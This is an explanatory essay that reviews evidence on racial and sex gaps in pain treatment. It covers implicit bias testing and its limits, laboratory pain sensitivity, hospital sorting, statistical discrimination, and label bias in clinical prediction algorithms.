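If a doctor averages 700 milliseconds in stage 3 and 780 in stage 5, with a standard deviation of 200, the score is (780 − 700) ÷ 200 = 0.40. By convention, a score of at least 0.15 indicates a slight preference for white people, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. Negative scores indicate a preference for Black people. A doctor with the same 80-millisecond delay but twice the standard deviation would score 0.20, which is labeled slight instead of moderate. The psychologist Hart Blanton told the New York Times that a few researchers chose these labels by looking at the spread of scores and deciding what seemed right (Tierney, 2008, *In Bias Test, Shades of Gray*).

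People's IAT scores also change a lot from one test to the next. In a 2020 review, Greenwald (one of the test's inventors) and Lai put the average correlation between two sittings at about 0.5. Suppose the average score is 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.40, and a doctor scores 0.70, a "strong" preference. The best guess for that doctor's next score is 0.53, and it could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 1.21. The IAT is therefore a poor way to diagnose an individual, though it can still compare the averages of large groups.

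### Why implicit bias seems a likely cause

Implicit bias could explain why Black patients often get fewer opioids even though few doctors say they prefer white patients. FitzGerald and Hurst (2017) argue in *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* that people who sincerely reject prejudice still grow up among demeaning images of some groups. The associations they absorb can affect their judgment without their intending it. For example, a doctor might see a Black patient as less competent and so decide not to prescribe a drug.

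Implicit bias could plausibly affect pain care because doctors rely on judgment and often have little time. FitzGerald and Hurst describe an experiment in which 81 physicians saw words about race too briefly to notice them. Words about Black or Hispanic people led to less serious diagnoses when the physicians were under high time pressure, but not when they had more time. However, only 2% of the physicians invited took part.

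The associations are common. A review of 15 studies, summarised in *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* (2022), found that 42% to 100% of healthcare providers showed anti-Black bias, depending on the study. FitzGerald and Hurst conclude that clinicians have about as much implicit bias as everyone else. Supporters of the theory do not necessarily think implicit bias explains most of the disparity. Green and colleagues, who ran the best-known study of doctors, explicitly decline to call it the largest or most important cause.

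### A treatment gap is not a measure of implicit bias

FitzGerald and Hurst report that 35 of the 42 studies they reviewed found implicit bias, but 25 of the 42 were vignette studies that did not measure it. When clinicians' answers varied with the patient's race or another characteristic, the reviewers assumed that implicit bias was partly responsible, reasoning that most clinicians intend to ignore these characteristics. They call this "the assumption method" and acknowledge that it does not isolate implicit attitudes. Twenty of the 35 positive findings rely on it, as do all the studies of gender bias in the review.

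Bias that shows up in such an experiment may be conscious. A doctor might deliberately withhold opioids from Black patients, believing they are more likely to misuse them. Others hold false beliefs about biology. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* discusses these beliefs as part of its evidence on implicit bias, even though the trainees who held them reported them openly on a questionnaire. A gap in hospital records is even weaker evidence of implicit bias, because it may not come from clinicians' judgments at all.

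### The heart attack study

To test the theory, researchers have to measure clinicians' implicit bias and compare it with their decisions. Green, Carney and colleagues (2007) were the first to do this, in *Implicit Bias Among Physicians and Its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions*. Residents in Boston and Atlanta read about a 50-year-old man with a probable heart attack and saw a photograph of either a Black or a white man, chosen at random. They decided whether to give thrombolysis, which dissolves blood clots, and then took the IAT. The residents reported no preference for either race, but their average IAT score showed a preference for white people (0.36).

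Green and colleagues excluded 67 residents who knew something about the study's purpose, leaving 220 in the main analysis. Overall, 52% of residents who saw a Black patient and 48% of those who saw a white one chose thrombolysis, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But residents with higher pro-white scores were less likely to choose thrombolysis for the Black patient and more likely to choose it for the white one. The difference between these two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

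Dawson and Arkes, as Tierney describes, noticed that residents with low scores strongly favoured the Black patient, while those with high scores favoured the white patient only slightly. The supposedly more biased doctors therefore treated the two patients more equally. In *Response to Dawson and Arkes*, Green, Carney and Banaji (2009) reply that their analysis tested only whether the two trends differed, and that it is a mistake to interpret doctors' behaviour at particular scores. They are right about what the test shows, but finding out which doctors treat Black patients worse requires looking at the treatment rates. Here, residents with scores near zero did not treat the two patients equally.

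The reply also states that the researchers "carefully offered no causal claims", but the original paper cites random assignment as a reason for "confidence in the causal interpretations that are drawn". The researchers randomised only the patient's race, not the doctors' scores.

Among the 67 residents who knew something about the study's purpose, the pattern reversed, and higher scorers were more likely to treat the Black patient. Green and colleagues see this as a sign that doctors can counteract their bias once they recognise it. It also shows how easily participants' guesses about a study can change its result.

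### Do scores predict who gets pain relief?

FitzGerald and Hurst report that in a 2012 study of 86 paediatricians by Sabin and Greenwald, those with stronger pro-white implicit bias scores were less willing to prescribe opioids to Black children, but not to white children. The study also covered urinary infections, asthma and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but the link with implicit bias was clear only for pain.

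Other vignette studies found no such link. Haider and colleagues tested trauma surgeons in a 2014 study and other surgical staff in a 2015 study. Most participants had pro-white scores, but these scores did not predict how participants would treat fictional patients.

Hirsh and colleagues thought earlier cases might have been too straightforward to bring out bias. They showed 129 residents and fellows 12 computer-simulated patients who each reported severe pain. In the clear cases, an X-ray confirmed a broken bone and the patient grimaced. In the ambiguous ones, the patient had hurt their back, the examination was mostly normal and their face showed little pain. The doctors responded to the difference between clear and ambiguous cases when the patient was white but not when they were Black. Neither the doctors' IAT scores nor their stated feelings about Black and white people explained why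 some were more affected by race than others.

This is important evidence against a simple version of the theory, because implicit bias is supposed to matter most in ambiguous cases. The evidence is weaker because the clear and ambiguous cases involved different injuries, and doctors have medical reasons to treat a fracture and a strained back differently.

Reviews of this research disagree. FitzGerald and Hurst report that every study that looked for a link between implicit bias and poorer care found one. But Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race* that a 2017 review by Dehon and colleagues found a significant link with clinical decisions in only two of nine studies. One reason for the difference is that FitzGerald and Hurst stopped their search in March 2013, before the studies by Haider and Hirsh came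 out. They also included studies of communication. They cite four papers as linking pro-white bias to decisions that favoured white patients, but two of those appear to use the same paediatricians, and a third is about bias against people with mental illness.

Clinicians may suppress their biases when they have time to think about a written case, so Fiscella and colleagues sent actors to doctors' offices to pose as new patients with advanced lung cancer and bone pain that their current opioids did not control. The 90 physicians had agreed to the visits but did not know when they would happen, and they identified the actor in only 15% of visits. Each physician saw either two Black or two white actors and was asked to take a pain-themed IAT afterwards.

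Physicians prescribed an opioid at 78% of visits by white actors and 70% of visits by Black actors. Physicians with higher IAT scores tended to favour white actors, while those with lower scores tended to favour Black actors. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was (p = 0.029). The researchers tested seven outcomes and found a pattern like this in two, but did not correct for the number of tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 30%. The result is promising because the physicians thought they were treating real patients, but it needs replication.

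*Pilot investigation into the influence of racial implicit bias* (Gonzalez, Deno and colleagues, 2026) also used actors, but over video and with interruptions and time pressure. Among 75 early-career physicians, IAT scores did not significantly predict who offered an opioid to a woman with broken ribs. However, only 28 physicians with usable scores saw a Black woman, and the confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.30 to 0.44, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

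Bias might also lead to too much treatment, which a study that counted only missed treatments would not detect. Kalbaugh, Beidelman and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Racial Bias and Unintentional Harm in Vascular Care*, compared the IAT scores of 218 specialists with the procedures they performed on patients whose poor circulation caused leg pain when walking. Among Black patients, but not white patients, having a specialist with a pro-white score was associated with higher odds of a procedure on the arteries below the knee, which has doubtful benefit for this kind of pain.

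### How doctors talk to patients

Clinicians' implicit bias predicts how they communicate more consistently than it predicts the treatment they give. FitzGerald and Hurst found three studies of real medical visits, and in all three, Black patients gave poorer ratings to clinicians with more implicit bias, at least under some conditions. The studies ranged from 15 to 134 clinicians. In the smallest, Black patients reacted worst to doctors who scored high on implicit bias but low on stated prejudice. In Fiscella's experiment, doctors with higher implicit bias scores made less effort to explore Black patients' concerns about pain, but they asked the routine questions about pain just as often and were no more likely to change the subject abruptly.

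Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that talking is more automatic than choosing a drug, so people have less chance to correct themselves. They also point out that most communication studies took place in real clinics, where doctors are tired and busy, while most treatment studies used written cases. If they are right, implicit bias could affect pain care indirectly, because patients who feel unheard may say less about their pain.

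Gonzalez and colleagues had previously used their simulated cases to study communication, and they revised the cases until the expected racial gap appeared. That is reasonable for designing a training exercise, but it makes the gap poor evidence of how doctors usually behave.

A newer study points to conscious beliefs instead. In *Clinician Bias and Patient Experience in Cancer Genetic Counseling* (2026), the IAT scores of 15 counsellors were almost unrelated to Black patients' ratings of them. Counsellors who openly endorsed more stereotypes about patients got lower ratings from Black patients for how well the two worked together (correlations of −0.32 to −0.39).

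### The dispute over prediction

Psychologists have argued for years about whether the IAT predicts discrimination outside medicine. In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues combined more than 100 studies and found that the IAT predicted behaviour between Black and white people better than self-reported attitudes did. The average correlation between IAT scores and this behaviour was about 0.24. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues analysed a larger set of results on race and ethnicity and found a correlation of about 0.15, with the IAT predicting behaviour no better than simple questionnaires did.

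If half of all doctors scored high on the IAT and half of all doctors discriminated, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that 57.5% of high scorers and 42.5% of low scorers discriminated. Nobody should use such a test to pick out biased doctors. But Greenwald and colleagues replied that small effects can matter a great deal when they affect many people, or the same person repeatedly. Oswald's team answered that nobody had shown how such effects add up in real life.

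A 2019 meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues offers each side some support. It covered 217 research reports and found that the IAT predicted behaviour slightly, even after accounting for stated attitudes. But results varied widely. The average correlation was 0.37 in a small group of studies with the most suitable methods and 0.02 in those with the least suitable. Most studies were much too small. Fiscella and colleagues note that the meta-analysis found weaker links between scores and behaviour for modified versions of the IAT, like the one they used, and for decisions about allocating resources.

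Even if doctors' IAT scores had no correlation with how they treat patients, that would not show that doctors treat patients equally. Suppose every doctor in a hospital gives Black patients 10% fewer opioids than white patients with the same pain. The hospital has a serious bias problem, but IAT scores can't predict which doctors are more biased because all of them are equally biased. Scores would also fail to predict treatment if the bias came from conscious beliefs about addiction, or from an automatic association between race and toughness that a test of "good" and "bad" words does not measure.

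Measurement error hides real effects too. If the true correlation between implicit bias and treatment were 0.20, a test with a reliability of 0.5 would show a correlation of only about 0.14, even if researchers measured treatment perfectly. They would need roughly 400 doctors to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, and most of the medical studies have fewer.

### Does changing the score change behaviour?

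If implicit bias causes discrimination, reducing it should reduce discrimination. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 492 studies, Forscher and colleagues found that many procedures changed people's scores on implicit tests, usually by a small amount. But they had little effect on behaviour, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour that did occur. This is a serious problem for training that aims to improve care by lowering IAT scores.

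It does not prove that implicit bias is harmless, because most of these studies used a single short laboratory session and few measured behaviour. *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians* makes a similar point and argues that programmes designed for a particular profession and decision have done better. A brief exercise might also change someone's test score without changing the underlying association, much as coaching can raise an exam score without improving knowledge.

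Another answer, which Payne and colleagues proposed in 2017, is that IAT scores mostly reflect the stereotypes that a person's surroundings bring to mind at that moment. This would explain why an individual's score is unstable while the average for a city or country changes slowly. If they are right, hospitals might do better to change the conditions in which doctors work than to retrain doctors one at a time.

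### Can training make pain care fairer?

Many hospitals offer implicit bias training, and some American states require it. Its effects on implicit bias scores seem to fade quickly. In a 2016 study, Lai and colleagues tested nine short exercises on more than 6,000 students. All nine reduced implicit racial bias immediately, but none still had an effect hours or days later.

In the most encouraging trial on pain, Hirsh and colleagues (2019) tried to change doctors' decisions directly. They had 436 residents and fellows make treatment decisions for virtual patients with chronic pain. They then randomly assigned the doctors who treated patients differently by race or social class to an intervention or a control group. Doctors in the intervention group were told about their own bias, interacted with virtual patients and watched videos of how pain affected the patients' lives.

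One week later, doctors in the intervention group had 85% lower odds than those in the control group of showing a bias against Black patients, and 76% lower odds of showing a bias against poorer patients. These are large effects. For example, if 60% of the control group were still biased against Black patients, 85% lower odds would mean that about 18% of the intervention group were. But the doctors had just learned that the researchers considered their decisions biased, so some may have taken care to treat the next virtual patients alike. The trial did not test whether they prescribed differently to real patients, or whether the effect lasted beyond a week.

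A smaller trial with a longer follow-up found no benefit. Mulchan, Theriault and colleagues (2025), in *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias*, studied 36 clinicians who treat children with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain and mostly affects people of African descent. Seventeen attended a 90-minute session on seeing patients as individuals and imagining their point of view, while the other 19 watched a recorded talk on good pain care.

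Three months later, the two groups did not differ significantly in IAT scores, stated attitudes or treatment choices for virtual patients. The average IAT score went from 0.45 to 0.49 in the trained group and from 0.45 to 0.37 in the other group. Many participants still found the training valuable, and most wanted less lecturing and more practice. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also could not have shown much improvement in racial equality, because the clinicians' treatment choices did not differ significantly by the patient's race in the first place.

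## What other explanations fit the evidence?

Some of the racial gap in treatment can arise even if clinicians are not prejudiced. Black and white patients often go to different hospitals, and some patients turn down drugs that others accept. Doctors may also guess a patient's risk of addiction from beliefs about the patient's group, which is still bias but need not involve hostility. Real differences in pain are a poor explanation because, in laboratory studies, Black people and women are on average more sensitive to pain than white people and men, which should lead to more treatment for them.

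### Pain in the laboratory

Researchers test pain sensitivity by applying heat, cold, pressure or some other controlled stimulus to volunteers. The pain threshold is the point at which the stimulus starts to hurt, and pain tolerance is the most a person will put up with. Volunteers may also rate how much a stimulus hurts. To combine studies that used different stimuli, researchers divide the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

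$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

*Racial and ethnic differences in experimental pain sensitivity* (2017) reviewed 41 studies and pooled those that compared Black and non-Hispanic white Americans. The figures below for women and men come from *Sex differences in the perception of noxious experimental stimuli* (1998) and, for pressure alone, from Vervullens, Haenen and colleagues (2022), in *Personal influencing factors for pressure pain threshold in healthy people*. The last column converts each effect into the chance that a random Black participant is more sensitive than a random white one, or a random woman more sensitive than a random man, assuming bell-shaped distributions. A chance of 50% would mean no difference.

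| Comparison | Measure | Effect size (d) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | Threshold | 0.06 | 52% |
| Black and white | Tolerance | 0.90 | 74% |
| Black and white | Pain ratings | 0.50 | 64% |
| Women and men | Threshold, all stimuli | 0.55 | 65% |
| Women and men | Tolerance, all stimuli | 0.57 | 66% |
| Women and men | Threshold, pressure only | 0.57 | 66% |

Even the largest of these effects leaves a lot of overlap. About one time in four, the white participant would have the lower tolerance.

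Black and white volunteers have nearly the same pain threshold, the point at which they start to feel pain, but Black volunteers have a much lower tolerance, meaning they stop the test sooner. *Racial/ethnic differences in experimental pain sensitivity and associated factors* also found no significant difference in threshold for heat, but Black, Asian and Hispanic participants rated the heat as more painful than white participants did.

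The size of the racial effect is less certain than it appears in the table. The pooled estimates varied with the size of the studies, which can happen when small studies are published only if their results are striking. *Elucidating factors contributing to disparities in pain-related experiences among adults* also reports that a meta-analysis in this field counted the findings of one cohort several times in some categories. Double counting makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

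The sex difference in pain depends on what researchers measure. *A systematic literature review of 10 years of research on sex/gender* (Racine, Tousignant-Laflamme and colleagues, 2012) covered 122 studies. Women tolerated less cold than men in 80% of the experiments that measured tolerance, but they reported more intense pain in only 40% of those that measured intensity. In a more recent trial, *Water temperature and biological sex influence cold pressor pain in healthy adults*, men kept a limb in water at 1°C or 3°C for about 38 seconds longer than women, but the two sexes rated the pain about equally. About half of the men reached the three-minute limit, so the true difference in tolerance may be larger.

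Many of the studies of sex differences in pain are weak. Vervullens and colleagues rated 40 of the 54 they reviewed as having a high risk of bias. In four studies, an effect of sex on pressure threshold disappeared after adjustment for other factors.

### Biology, experience or the test itself?

Researchers have proposed biological causes for both differences. *Cutaneous pigmentation modulates skin sensitivity via tyrosinase-dependent dopaminergic signalling* links heat sensitivity to the chemistry that produces skin pigment, and reports that dark-skinned people are more sensitive than light-skinned people. That theory does not easily explain why Asian participants, many of whom have light skin, rated heat almost as painful as Black participants did.

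Hormones may explain the sex difference. According to IASP, boys and girls do not differ consistently in laboratory tests, and differences seem to appear around puberty. Hormones change then, but boys also learn around that age that men are supposed to put up with pain. Testosterone seems to relieve pain in animals, though *The role of androgens on experimental pain sensitivity* (2025) describes its effect in humans as unclear. The social explanation is also uncertain. Of three studies in the Vervullens review that measured how strongly people identified with a gender role, only one found an effect on pressure threshold.

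The best evidence on social causes of racial differences in pain comes from brain scans. Losin and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and sociocultural mediators of ethnic differences in pain*, applied painful heat to 28 Black, 30 Hispanic and 30 white Americans. The Black participants rated the heat as more painful, but a pattern of brain activity that tracks pain from harmful stimuli responded similarly in all three groups. Activity differed in regions involved in emotion and in judging how much something matters.

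Losin and colleagues compared the groups on 19 social and psychological measures, and three differed clearly. Black participants had experienced more discrimination, had responded to it more often (for example by filing a complaint), and trusted the experimenter less. Differences in how often people had responded to discrimination statistically accounted for part of the gap in pain ratings. This is a correlation among 81 people, so it can't establish that discrimination made the heat hurt more. The same white man in his thirties ran every session, so nobody knows whether the gap would have been smaller with a Black experimenter.

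Other studies support the same explanation. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* describes an experiment with 97 adults in which experiences of racism accounted for the racial difference in heat sensitivity. In *Examining associations among daily discrimination, psychosocial risk factors, and pain outcomes*, people with chronic back pain who reported more discrimination also reported worse pain. But Black participants still had more severe pain after adjustment for depression and insomnia, so those two problems can't fully explain how discrimination affects pain.

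Some of the difference may come from the instruments. *Secondary analysis*, by Meeker, Kim and colleagues, found problems with the validity of a questionnaire that asks people to imagine painful situations, because some items did not suit minority participants. Tolerance tests measure willingness to continue as well as pain, so participants who distrust the experimenter may stop early for that reason.

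### Why greater sensitivity doesn't justify less treatment

These findings make the treatment gap harder to defend, whatever their cause. If the same fracture hurts one group more, equal treatment would leave that group in more pain. A few of the trainees in Hoffman's survey endorsed the belief that Black people have less sensitive nerve endings, but the laboratory evidence points in the opposite direction.

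A group's greater sensitivity to pain doesn't justify discounting its pain scores. Suppose a doctor thinks that women rate any injury one point higher than men, and so treats a woman's 7 as a 6. Under the British thresholds, she could get codeine instead of morphine. If the injury really does hurt her more, 7 is the correct score and the discount leaves her undertreated. The discount would make sense only if women reported more pain than they felt, and no laboratory test can show that, because the only measure of what they felt is what they reported. Similar brain activity doesn't show over-reporting either, because the IASP defines pain as an experience. A Black participant whose scan resembles a white participant's can still be in more pain.

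Average differences between groups in laboratory pain studies also add little once a patient has rated their own pain. If a patient with a broken arm rates the pain 8 out of 10, the doctor learns more from that rating than from the patient's race or sex.

### What patients ask for and accept

Treatment also depends on what patients want. If Black patients decline opioids more often than white patients do, treatment rates would differ even if doctors offered the drugs equally. Suppose doctors had offered an opioid to 45% of emergency patients in each group. To produce the national rates of 40% for white patients and 32% for Black patients, 11% of the white patients and 29% of the Black patients offered one would have had to refuse. That difference in refusal rates is large but possible.

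If some groups are more wary of opioids than others, we would expect a gap in opioids but not in milder drugs, since few people object to ibuprofen. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Limb Fractures* found that pattern among 8,347 children with broken limbs at one Boston hospital. After adjustment for pain score, Black and Hispanic children had lower odds of getting an opioid than white children (odds ratios of 0.61 and 0.66) but were more likely to get some kind of painkiller. Parents' wariness of opioids could explain this pattern, but so could staff noticing the children's pain and withholding the stronger drug. A record of every offer, as well as every dose, would show whether parents declined opioids or staff didn't offer them.

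Patients' preferences also depend partly on how clinicians behave. A patient who has had bad experiences with doctors may refuse morphine or never ask for it. That is the patient's own choice, but earlier bias could have contributed to it.

A language barrier can make it harder to rate pain, ask for a second dose or understand a drug's risks. This could plausibly explain some of the gap for Hispanic patients, although in the Los Angeles fracture study ethnicity still predicted treatment after adjustment for such differences. Adjusting for pain scores does not remove the effect of a language barrier, because the barrier can distort the scores. Language can explain little of the gap between Black and white Americans, most of whom speak English.

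### Different hospitals

Black and white patients could get unequal care even if every hospital treated its own patients equally. Suppose hospital A gives pain relief to 80% of its patients and hospital B to 50%, regardless of race. If 30% of white patients and 70% of Black patients go to hospital B, then:

$$\text{White patients: } 0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 71\%$$

$$\text{Black patients: } 0.3 \times 80\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 59\%$$

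The 12-point gap is the difference between the hospitals (30 points) multiplied by the difference in attendance (40%). Sorting produces a large gap only when the hospitals differ a lot and patients are strongly separated between them. With the same separation, hospitals would have to differ by 20 points to produce the eight-point gap in American emergency departments. In a case like this, training staff to treat Black and white patients alike would not narrow the gap, because they already do, but treating more of the patients at Hospital B would.

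Several studies, including the Boston study and the Atlanta fracture study, have found gaps within a single hospital, which this kind of sorting can't explain. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescriptions at Discharge* (Rambachan et al., 2021) found that Black patients leaving one hospital's medical service were less likely than white patients to get opioids to take home. Their prescriptions also covered fewer days, 15.7 compared with 17.8 after adjustment. Asian patients were the most likely to get an opioid.

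Morden and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to 310 American health systems, which are networks of hospitals and clinics under common management. They used 2016 and 2017 claims for patients under 65 on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers older people and some younger people with disabilities. Black and white patients were about equally likely to fill at least one opioid prescription in a year (50.2% and 52.2%). But Black patients' average annual dose was 36% lower, at 5,190 morphine milligram equivalents compared with 8,082. That is about 14 milligrams a day compared with 22.

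There was almost no gap in who received an opioid, but there was a gap in dose. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, white patients got the higher average dose in 91% of health systems, and their dose was at least 15% higher in 75% of systems. The main reason for the gap therefore can't be that patients of different races use different systems. But one system can include a well-staffed suburban clinic and an overstretched city one, so patients of different races could still be going to different clinics within it. Insurance claims also contain no pain scores, and they don't show which dose was right.

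Milwaukee's Froedtert & the Medical College of Wisconsin was one of the few systems where Black patients got more opioids. Biesboer, Al Tannir and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why in *Drivers of Opioid Prescriptions for Medicare Patients at an Urban Tertiary Center*. Among 17,105 Medicare patients who got an opioid prescription, Black patients averaged 1.43 more prescriptions than white patients over a year. Adjusting for age, sex, a readmission risk score and the number of illnesses cut the difference to 0.67. Adjusting for patients' specific illnesses cut it to 0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

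Two diagnoses had a large effect on the comparison between Black and white patients. Sickle cell disease affected 4.8% of the Black patients and almost none of the white ones, and patients with it got about 9.9 extra prescriptions. That would raise Black patients' average by about 0.47. A diagnosis of drug abuse was also more common among Black patients (13.8% compared with 5.4%) and was associated with 5.2 extra prescriptions, which adds another 0.44.

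The Milwaukee study shows how much the mix of illnesses can matter, though elsewhere it could have the opposite effect. But adjusting for diagnoses can also hide bias. If doctors are quicker to record drug abuse in Black patients, the adjustment counts that bias as a real difference between patients. The study also left out everyone who got no opioid, so it can't show whether some patients went without one they needed.

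### Judging people by their group's average

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging an individual by the average of a group. A doctor with no ill will towards Black patients might still prescribe them fewer opioids, believing that they are more likely to misuse or sell the drugs. This is bias as defined here, because the patient's group changes the decision.

Small differences in belief can have large effects. Suppose a doctor believes that 4% of group X and 2% of group Y misuse opioids, and that half of the people who misuse them ask for a drug by name, as do 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients from each group:

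| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers who ask by name | 20 | 10 |
| Other patients who ask by name | 96 | 98 |
| Chance that someone who asks is a misuser | 17% | 9% |

If the doctor refuses the drug to anyone whose risk seems to be above 15%, they will refuse every patient in group X who asks for it by name, including 96 who would not have misused it, but no one in group Y. This happens even if the doctor's averages are exactly right.

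In *Racial-Ethnic Disparities in Opioid Prescriptions at Emergency Department Visits*, Singhal, Tien and Hsia (2016) tested their suspicion that emergency doctors use race as a cue, often unknowingly, when a patient has a complaint that doctors associate with drug-seeking. If so, the racial gap in opioid prescribing should appear for those complaints but not for conditions like fractures. Their results mostly fit, except that they found no gap for toothache, which doctors also associate with drug-seeking. But the results could look the same if doctors simply took Black patients' pain less seriously when no X-ray confirmed it.

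Doses given in hospital are a better test of whether worries about diversion explain the gap, because a patient can't sell an injection. The Boston study counted drugs given in the emergency department and still found a gap among children. Fear that patients will sell their pills therefore can't be the whole explanation, although staff might still worry about exposing a child to an addictive drug for the first time.

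Nobody has good evidence that the averages are accurate. The Milwaukee figures are weak evidence that Black patients misuse drugs more, because they come from one system, cover people who were already getting opioids, and count diagnoses that doctors chose to record. "Drug abuse" in those records also covers more than prescribed painkillers. Overdose deaths are another poor guide. Geisel School of Medicine's *New Study Finds Substantial Racial Inequities in Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder* quotes a researcher saying that opioid deaths had risen more among Black people over the previous decade than in any other group. A faster rise does not mean a higher rate, and many of these deaths involve illegally made fentanyl rather than prescribed drugs.

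A doctor relying on averages would need to know how likely this kind of patient, with this complaint, is to misuse a few days' supply. Diversion is especially hard to measure because people who sell their pills have reason to hide it. If doctors were tracking real averages, one might also expect the prescribing gap to have changed as the pattern of addiction did, but in emergency departments it barely changed between 1999 and 2020.

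### Which studies could tell them apart?

Even within one hospital, Black patients may tend to see doctors who prescribe less to everyone. Comparing each doctor's Black patients with the same doctor's white patients rules out that explanation. Dickason, Chauhan and colleagues (2015), in *Racial Differences in Opiate Administration for Pain Relief*, looked at physicians' characteristics as well as patients' in one emergency department. But comparing types of doctor, such as younger and older ones, does not show how any one doctor treats two similar patients.

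The main weakness of within-doctor comparisons is that the doctor's patients still differ from one another. More of the Black patients may have declined a drug, or had an illness that the record doesn't describe well. Any gap that remains after accounting for these differences could come from prejudice or from beliefs about addiction.

Randomised vignettes remove those differences, and they can also separate prejudice from statistical discrimination if the researcher varies what the doctors know. The researcher could tell half of the doctors that the patient has no history of drug misuse and has never sought opioids from several doctors at once. The racial gap should shrink in that half if it comes from guesses about addiction, but change little if it comes from taking Black patients' pain less seriously. The main weakness is still that the doctors aren't treating real patients. Doctors may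 also use a patient's race to assume things the vignette leaves out, such as income or whether someone at home can help.

An outcome test compares what happens to patients after treatment. If doctors demand stronger reasons before giving opioids to Black patients, the Black patients who get them should, on average, misuse them less than the white patients who get them. The test uses real patients and doesn't require doctors to answer a questionnaire.

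The average patient may be a poor guide to the borderline one. Suppose doctors prescribe to anyone whose risk of misuse is below 10%, regardless of race. Half of the white patients below that line have a risk of 1% and half have a risk of 9%, so 5% of them misuse the drug. Half of the Black patients below it have a risk of 1% and half have a risk of 5%, so 3% do. Doctors applied the same standard to both groups, but the lower misuse rate among Black patients makes it look as if they faced a stricter one. A fair test would compare only the patients who barely qualified, but medical records don't identify them.

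## What does an algorithm learn from pain records?

An algorithm learns whatever its training label measures. If the label is treatment, the algorithm learns who got treated, which can differ from who needed treatment. Researchers have found a similar problem in software that selects patients for extra care. If the label is patients' own reports of pain, the algorithm can pick up pain that doctors overlooked. Researchers have found some evidence of this in software that reads knee X-rays.

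### Accurate about the wrong thing

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients from each of two groups, A and B, and 80% of each group need strong pain relief. Staff give it to 90% of the patients in group A who need it but only 70% of those in group B, and to nobody who doesn't need it. A developer then trains a model on the hospital's records to predict which patients get strong pain relief.

| | Group A | Group B |
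|---|---|---|
| Patients who need treatment | 800 | 800 |
| Patients whom staff treated | 720 | 560 |
| Model's average prediction | 72% | 56% |
| Treatment rate in the records | 72% | 56% |
| True rate of need | 80% | 80% |

The developer would test the model on records left out of the training. Those records also show treatment rates of 72% and 56%, so the model looks accurate for both groups. But it understates need by 8 points in group A and 24 points in group B. Collecting more records from the same hospital wouldn't help, because they would contain the same undertreatment. The model can learn this gap even if the records omit race, as long as other recorded information, such as the clinic, differs between the groups.

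The error can also sustain itself. If staff treat the share of each group that the model predicts, next year's records will again show treatment rates of 72% and 56%, and a new model trained on them will look just as accurate.

The example assumes that staff don't overtreat anyone. If doctors prescribe too many opioids to white patients with back pain, a model trained on prescriptions will learn to recommend too many.

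Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that label bias, which arises when an algorithm predicts a substitute for the outcome of interest, is harder to detect than other biases. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that more information can make this bias worse, using the example of an algorithm that predicts arrests as a substitute for crime. The same thing could happen in pain care if patients who live far from a clinic get less treatment but have more untreated illness. Adding their home address would help the model predict treatment but lower the scores of people who need more help.

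### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known real case concerns illness in general rather than pain. Many American health systems use software to select patients with complex health needs for programmes that give them extra help. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, which comes from one researcher's university, the software automatically selected patients with risk scores at or above the 97th percentile and referred those between the 55th and 96th to their doctors for a decision.

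The algorithm was trained to predict the future cost of a patient's care. Its predictions were accurate in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* reports that at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

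Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected. A simple headcount would therefore have shown them as overrepresented, even though the algorithm was passing over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose.

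Changing the label removed most of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted chronic illnesses as well as cost. Among patients with the same score, Black patients' excess of chronic illnesses fell by 84% according to NIHCM, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. The manufacturer had confirmed the original bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, so it wasn't limited to one health system.

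The new label, a count of chronic illnesses, is better, but it includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it may still understate illness in people who see doctors less. Measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol are less affected by this problem, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

### Learning from patients' own ratings

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also worked on a 2021 study of knee pain, led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson, in which the label came from the patients. The study asked why Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the usual way of reading X-rays might miss some of the damage. Radiologists grade the damage from 0 to 4 on the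 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and comes from research on white British populations.

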